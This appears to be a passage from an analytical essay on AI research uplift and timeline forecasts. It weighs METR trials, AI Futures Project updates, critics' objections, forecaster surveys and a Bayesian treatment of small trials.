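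An uplift that never grows (u = 0) has no effect on the long-run pace, because researchers get ahead at first but then reach the harder problems sooner. If r is 1, a permanent uplift of 2.83, Kwa's figure from Anthropic's code output, would eventually make algorithms 2.83 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient every year, that is a lead of about eleven months.

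A productivity trial measures the level of uplift, but the equation depends mostly on u, how much uplift grows with each step in capability. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 comes closer to measuring u because it compares two models, and an index can measure the capability gap between them.

Forethought has an online calculator for this kind of feedback. With a present speedup of 2 and an r of 1.6, it projects that research labor will grow nearly a thousandfold within 12 months and a millionfold within 19. Forecasters who have used it disagree about whether the calculation is valid before AI does all the research. The calculation is hard to defend until someone measures u.

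### Uplift in the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, maintains a public forecasting model. Its early estimate of the present speedup relied on a late 2024 survey of four researchers at leading AI companies. Their median answer was that AI research was going 1.15 times as fast as it would have without any post-2022 AI. Using Greenblatt's exponent, that corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 1.29. The sample is so small that, even if it were random, the range from the lowest answer to the highest would miss the median view of all such researchers one time in eight.

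The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At first the group estimated when this milestone would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the reason was that Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he judged an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

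In August the group added a method that uses uplift directly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that coding uplift minus one grows exponentially, which gives

months left = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median values were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Growing from 2 to 20 would take 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in May 2028.

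Kokotajlo treated the lower result from METR's late-2025 trial, 1.04, as a rough floor for present uplift, because selection had biased the trial downward. The highest figure in Kokotajlo's evidence was 4, the average from an April survey of Anthropic staff. The table shows how much the choice of present uplift matters if 20 is the right target.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Months left if doubling takes 5 months | Months left if it takes 3.5 months |
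|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (METR's new developers) | 44 | 31 |
| 1.2 (METR's returning developers) | 33 | 23 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 21 | 15 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 13 | 9 |

The difference between 1.04 and 1.2 is far too small for METR's trial to detect, but it moves the milestone by almost a year. The confidence interval for the returning developers corresponds to speed factors from 0.92 to 1.61. The upper end gives 25 months, while the lower end gives no date because uplift minus one is negative, so doubling it never reaches 19.

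The doubling time is also fragile. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date. They argue that staff probably exaggerate, but that this would distort the trend only if the exaggeration had grown. That holds if staff exaggerate the gain by a constant factor, but not if they overstate their total speed by a constant factor. If that factor were only 1.2, the true uplifts would be 1.04 and 3.33, and the doubling time before the Mythos Preview adjustment would fall from two months to 1.2. If it were 1.5, as in METR's first trial, the earlier uplift would be below 1, meaning a slowdown, and no doubling time could be calculated.

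Forecasting from time horizons, from uplift and from AI companies' revenue gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The three forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, a spread of more than two years.

### After METR's assessment

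The group's latest version, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), responds to METR's report on Anthropic. It calculates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 and compares this with the group's forecasts from less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

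The model produces many simulated histories, each with different values for the uncertain quantities. They then kept only those in which AI's contribution reached 1.7 in November 2026. In these histories, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This milestone is reached when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May made the date later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the histories that met the first condition.

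Filtering is a sound way to learn from data if the model is roughly right. But when an observation had less than a 4% chance under the model, the histories that survive filtering are unusual, and the model's structure may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the problem but reached no strong conclusions. They also ran simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They all now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

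One of those extrapolations uses Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated. Mowshowitz cites a similar calculation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The two results agree, but both rely on data from the same company, so together they are little more evidence than either one alone.

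### A line through two trials

METR's trials seem to offer a trend that doesn't rely on company data or self-reports. The time ratio fell from 1.19 in the first trial to 0.82 for the developers who returned, so AI's effect on their speed improved by a factor of 1.45 (1.19 ÷ 0.82).

On the logarithmic scale, the standard errors of the two estimates are about 0.08 and 0.14. If the estimates are independent, the change has a standard error of √(0.08² + 0.14²), or about 0.16, and its interval runs from a factor of 1.05 to 2.0. The next table treats that change as one year's growth and extends it for another year.

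| Growth per year | Time ratio a year later | Speed factor a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 1.45 | 0.57 | 1.77 |
| 2.0 | 0.41 | 2.44 |

At the low end, AI's effect hardly changes in a year, while at the high end developers soon work two and a half times as fast with AI as without it.

Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the 0.82 as exact. If chance made the second result look too good, the starting point and the growth rate are both too high, and both errors raise the forecast. Allowing for that, the speed factor a year later is between 0.99 and 3.2. The growth rate also depends on the time between the trials. If they were really eight months apart, growth per year would be 1.75, with an interval from 1.08 to 2.8.

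Bias is a larger problem than sampling error. Developers withheld tasks from the later trial and many heavy AI users did not take part, so the true improvement was probably larger than 1.45. Using the new developers' time ratio of 0.96 instead gives an improvement of only 1.24, but that comparison also involves different people and projects. The returning developers had also gained months of practice, so some of the change came from their experience rather than from better tools.

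The tools also changed between the trials, from code editors to agents. This may be a one-time change, in which case the trend overstates later growth, or it may be the start of faster growth. Two points can't show which, because a straight line fits any two points. METR's pilot has since found a factor of 1.8 between two models on one engineering task, more than the central trend would give for a whole year, but the task and the comparison were both different.

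### Compounding a doubled pace

Cotra's November essay instead extrapolates from the acceleration at Anthropic, where it estimates that researchers work about ten times as fast with AI. Cotra argues that, by default, we should expect this uplift to keep growing as models improve. Better models speed up research, which produces better models sooner. If the acceleration compounds in this way, an extrapolation that the essay's subtitle calls naive leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra describes the tenfold estimate as "very uncertain" and considers substantially more or less plausible too.

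As a hypothetical example of compounding, suppose the pace doubles each time a company makes what used to be two years of progress. Starting from a pace of 2, the next doubling takes just under nine months, the one after that takes about four, and the pace becomes infinite after 17 months. The table shows how many months it takes to reach a goal, depending on how far away it is.

| Progress still needed, in years at the old pace | Pace stays at 2 | Pace rises to 4 and stays there | Pace keeps doubling |
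|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| 5 | 30 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 60 months | 33 months | 17 months |

The forecast for a distant goal depends mostly on whether the acceleration ever stops, which hardly affects the forecast for a nearby one. On these assumptions, superintelligence arrives within a year only if it was less than about 3.4 years away at the old pace. So people who agree about the measured doubling can still disagree about the date because they disagree about how far away superintelligence was, which METR didn't measure.

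*AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, a blog post by linch, makes a looser version of the argument, suggesting that a twofold speedup this year may lead to a fourfold one, then an eightfold one. But linch thinks superhuman AI could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029 even if this year's doubling never repeats.

### Objections to the extrapolation

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes both the start of the argument and its final step. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, but people with long timelines usually doubt the step after that, from an AI that is superhuman at research to one that matches top experts at nearly everything. That step may require data from fields outside AI that a company can't collect quickly. METR's findings at Anthropic don't address that doubt.

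Tadepalli doubts that today's uplift is close to ten. Greenblatt's formula implies that a company whose researchers were seven times as fast with AI would rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, or fire 98% of its researchers, than lose its AI models. Tadepalli suspects that few people at Anthropic would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use current models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts those answers to an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

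Asking what people would give up is a good way to make them think about value. But the baseline in OpenAI's question was GPT-5.2, an older but already useful model, so the 1.3 isn't the uplift over having no AI. *My picture of the present in AI*, written last spring, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026. If that was roughly the uplift from GPT-5.2, the total uplift is about 1.8 and overall progress is about 1.25 times as fast. That is well above Tadepalli's figure and far below Cotra's.

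Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind. Many people had stopped counting it as a leading laboratory, but its newest models have caught up on public benchmarks. If AI uplift determined which company leads, DeepMind should have fallen further behind, because its internal models were weaker. Its recovery is only mild evidence against that view, since DeepMind may also have had substantial uplift, and Tadepalli concedes that its unreleased models may still be weaker.

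Tom Davidson of Forethought offers a more sympathetic reading in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He divides the feedback loop into three stages, which correspond to the terms of the equation. More capable models supply more research labor (u), more labor adds to total research effort (α), and more effort produces more capable models (λ ÷ β). Multiplying the three terms gives u × r.

Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence about the first stage, because capabilities rose by only about two years' worth of progress while research labor apparently grew a lot. The findings count slightly in favor of the second stage, because Anthropic couldn't have sped up as it did if extra labor were useless without faster growth in computing power. But they don't test the more moderate view that chips will limit progress to several times today's pace, as in the middle column of the table. Some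 algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so progress may have to wait for larger training runs however good the researchers are.

Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration needs another explanation for it. Davidson points out that if non-AI inputs didn't speed up much either, research effort must be producing more progress than people thought, which strengthens the third stage. A skeptic about uplift should therefore raise their estimate of r, unless hiring or computing power for experiments grew unusually fast. Tadepalli believes computing power did, and calculates that doubling it relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but "could still go either way".

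### What forecasters expected

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on how likely such an acceleration was. They asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on general questions. The main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines chips and algorithms by measuring how much more computing power the old algorithms would have needed to match a newer model.

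The experts' median probability for this threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts gave a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. That assumption multiplied the superforecasters' odds of acceleration by 2.5 but hardly changed the experts'. The experts may have already expected such a result, or thought it proved little. Neither group thought that AI beating people at day-long research tasks would be informative, since many participants expected it to do so by 2027 anyway.

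The groups disagreed much more about consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. METR warns that the sample was small and that individual answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The survey also predates the assessment of Anthropic by more than a year, so its probabilities are useful mainly as a record of what people believed before that evidence was available.

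Among other early forecasters, Greenblatt expected a smaller speedup this year than METR's central figures imply. The AI Futures Project judged in August that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and in November that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These judgments concern different things, but the change in tone between them came largely from one report about one company.

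Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and then to November 2027. A forecaster who thinks their next revision will probably be to an earlier date should make it now. Repeated revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that a forecaster has been reacting too slowly, although two are far too few to establish this.

Recent forecasts differ widely. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while the economist Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

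### A small trial in a Bayesian forecast

With views this far apart, a forecaster should neither ignore a small trial nor let it decide the matter. Bayesian updating gives it a definite weight. The forecaster starts with a prior, which is a range of beliefs before seeing the trial, and combines it with the trial's result according to how precise each is. On the logarithmic scale,

new estimate = w × trial result + (1 − w) × prior estimate

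w = v ÷ (v + s² + 2τ²)

where v is the variance of the prior, s is the trial's standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of true effects between settings. The τ² counts twice because both the trial's setting and the target may be unusual. It is the same widening that turns a confidence interval into a prediction interval.

A forecaster in early 2025 might have believed that AI made coders at a leading AI company 1.3 times as fast, with a 95% range from 0.8 to 2.1. METR's first trial then found a speed factor of 0.84. The table uses the τ of 0.3 from the meta-analysis, under the assumption that every trial gets the same result.

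| Evidence | Weight on the trial | New estimate for the company |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, ignoring differences between settings | 91% | 0.87 |
| METR's trial, widened for those differences | 25% | 1.16 |
| A trial a hundred times as large, also widened | 26% | 1.16 |
| A trial a quarter of the size, at the company itself | 71% | 0.95 |

Taking the trial's result at face value would change the estimate from a speedup to a slowdown. But the result's uncertainty should be widened to allow for differences between settings. The estimate then falls from 1.3 to 1.16, and the 95% range is still about 0.8 to 1.8. Recruiting 1,600 developers instead of 16 would make no visible difference to these figures. A trial at the company with about 60 tasks would move the estimate more than twice as far, because it would need no allowance for differences between settings.

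A forecaster can handle known biases in the same way, by shifting the result and adding to its variance. For example, the returning developers in METR's later trial had a speed factor of 1.22, which moves the estimate from 1.30 to 1.28 under the same prior. If the forecaster thinks selection made the measured factor too low, and raises it by about 20% with almost as much uncertainty, the estimate rises to 1.34 instead. The correction reverses the direction of the update, but both updates are too small to matter.

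The same arithmetic applies to evidence from inside the target company. Suppose someone's August forecast for AI's effect on the pace of progress had a median of 1.2 and a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the whole acceleration is roughly a 90% range, and the uncertainty about AI's part is similar, an estimate of 1.7 for AI's part should raise the forecaster's median to about 1.4. Keeping only the model histories that match 1.7 treats METR's estimate as nearly exact. Raising the median all the way to 1.7 would be reasonable if the forecaster had independent evidence supporting that estimate, or had concluded that the August forecast was badly made.
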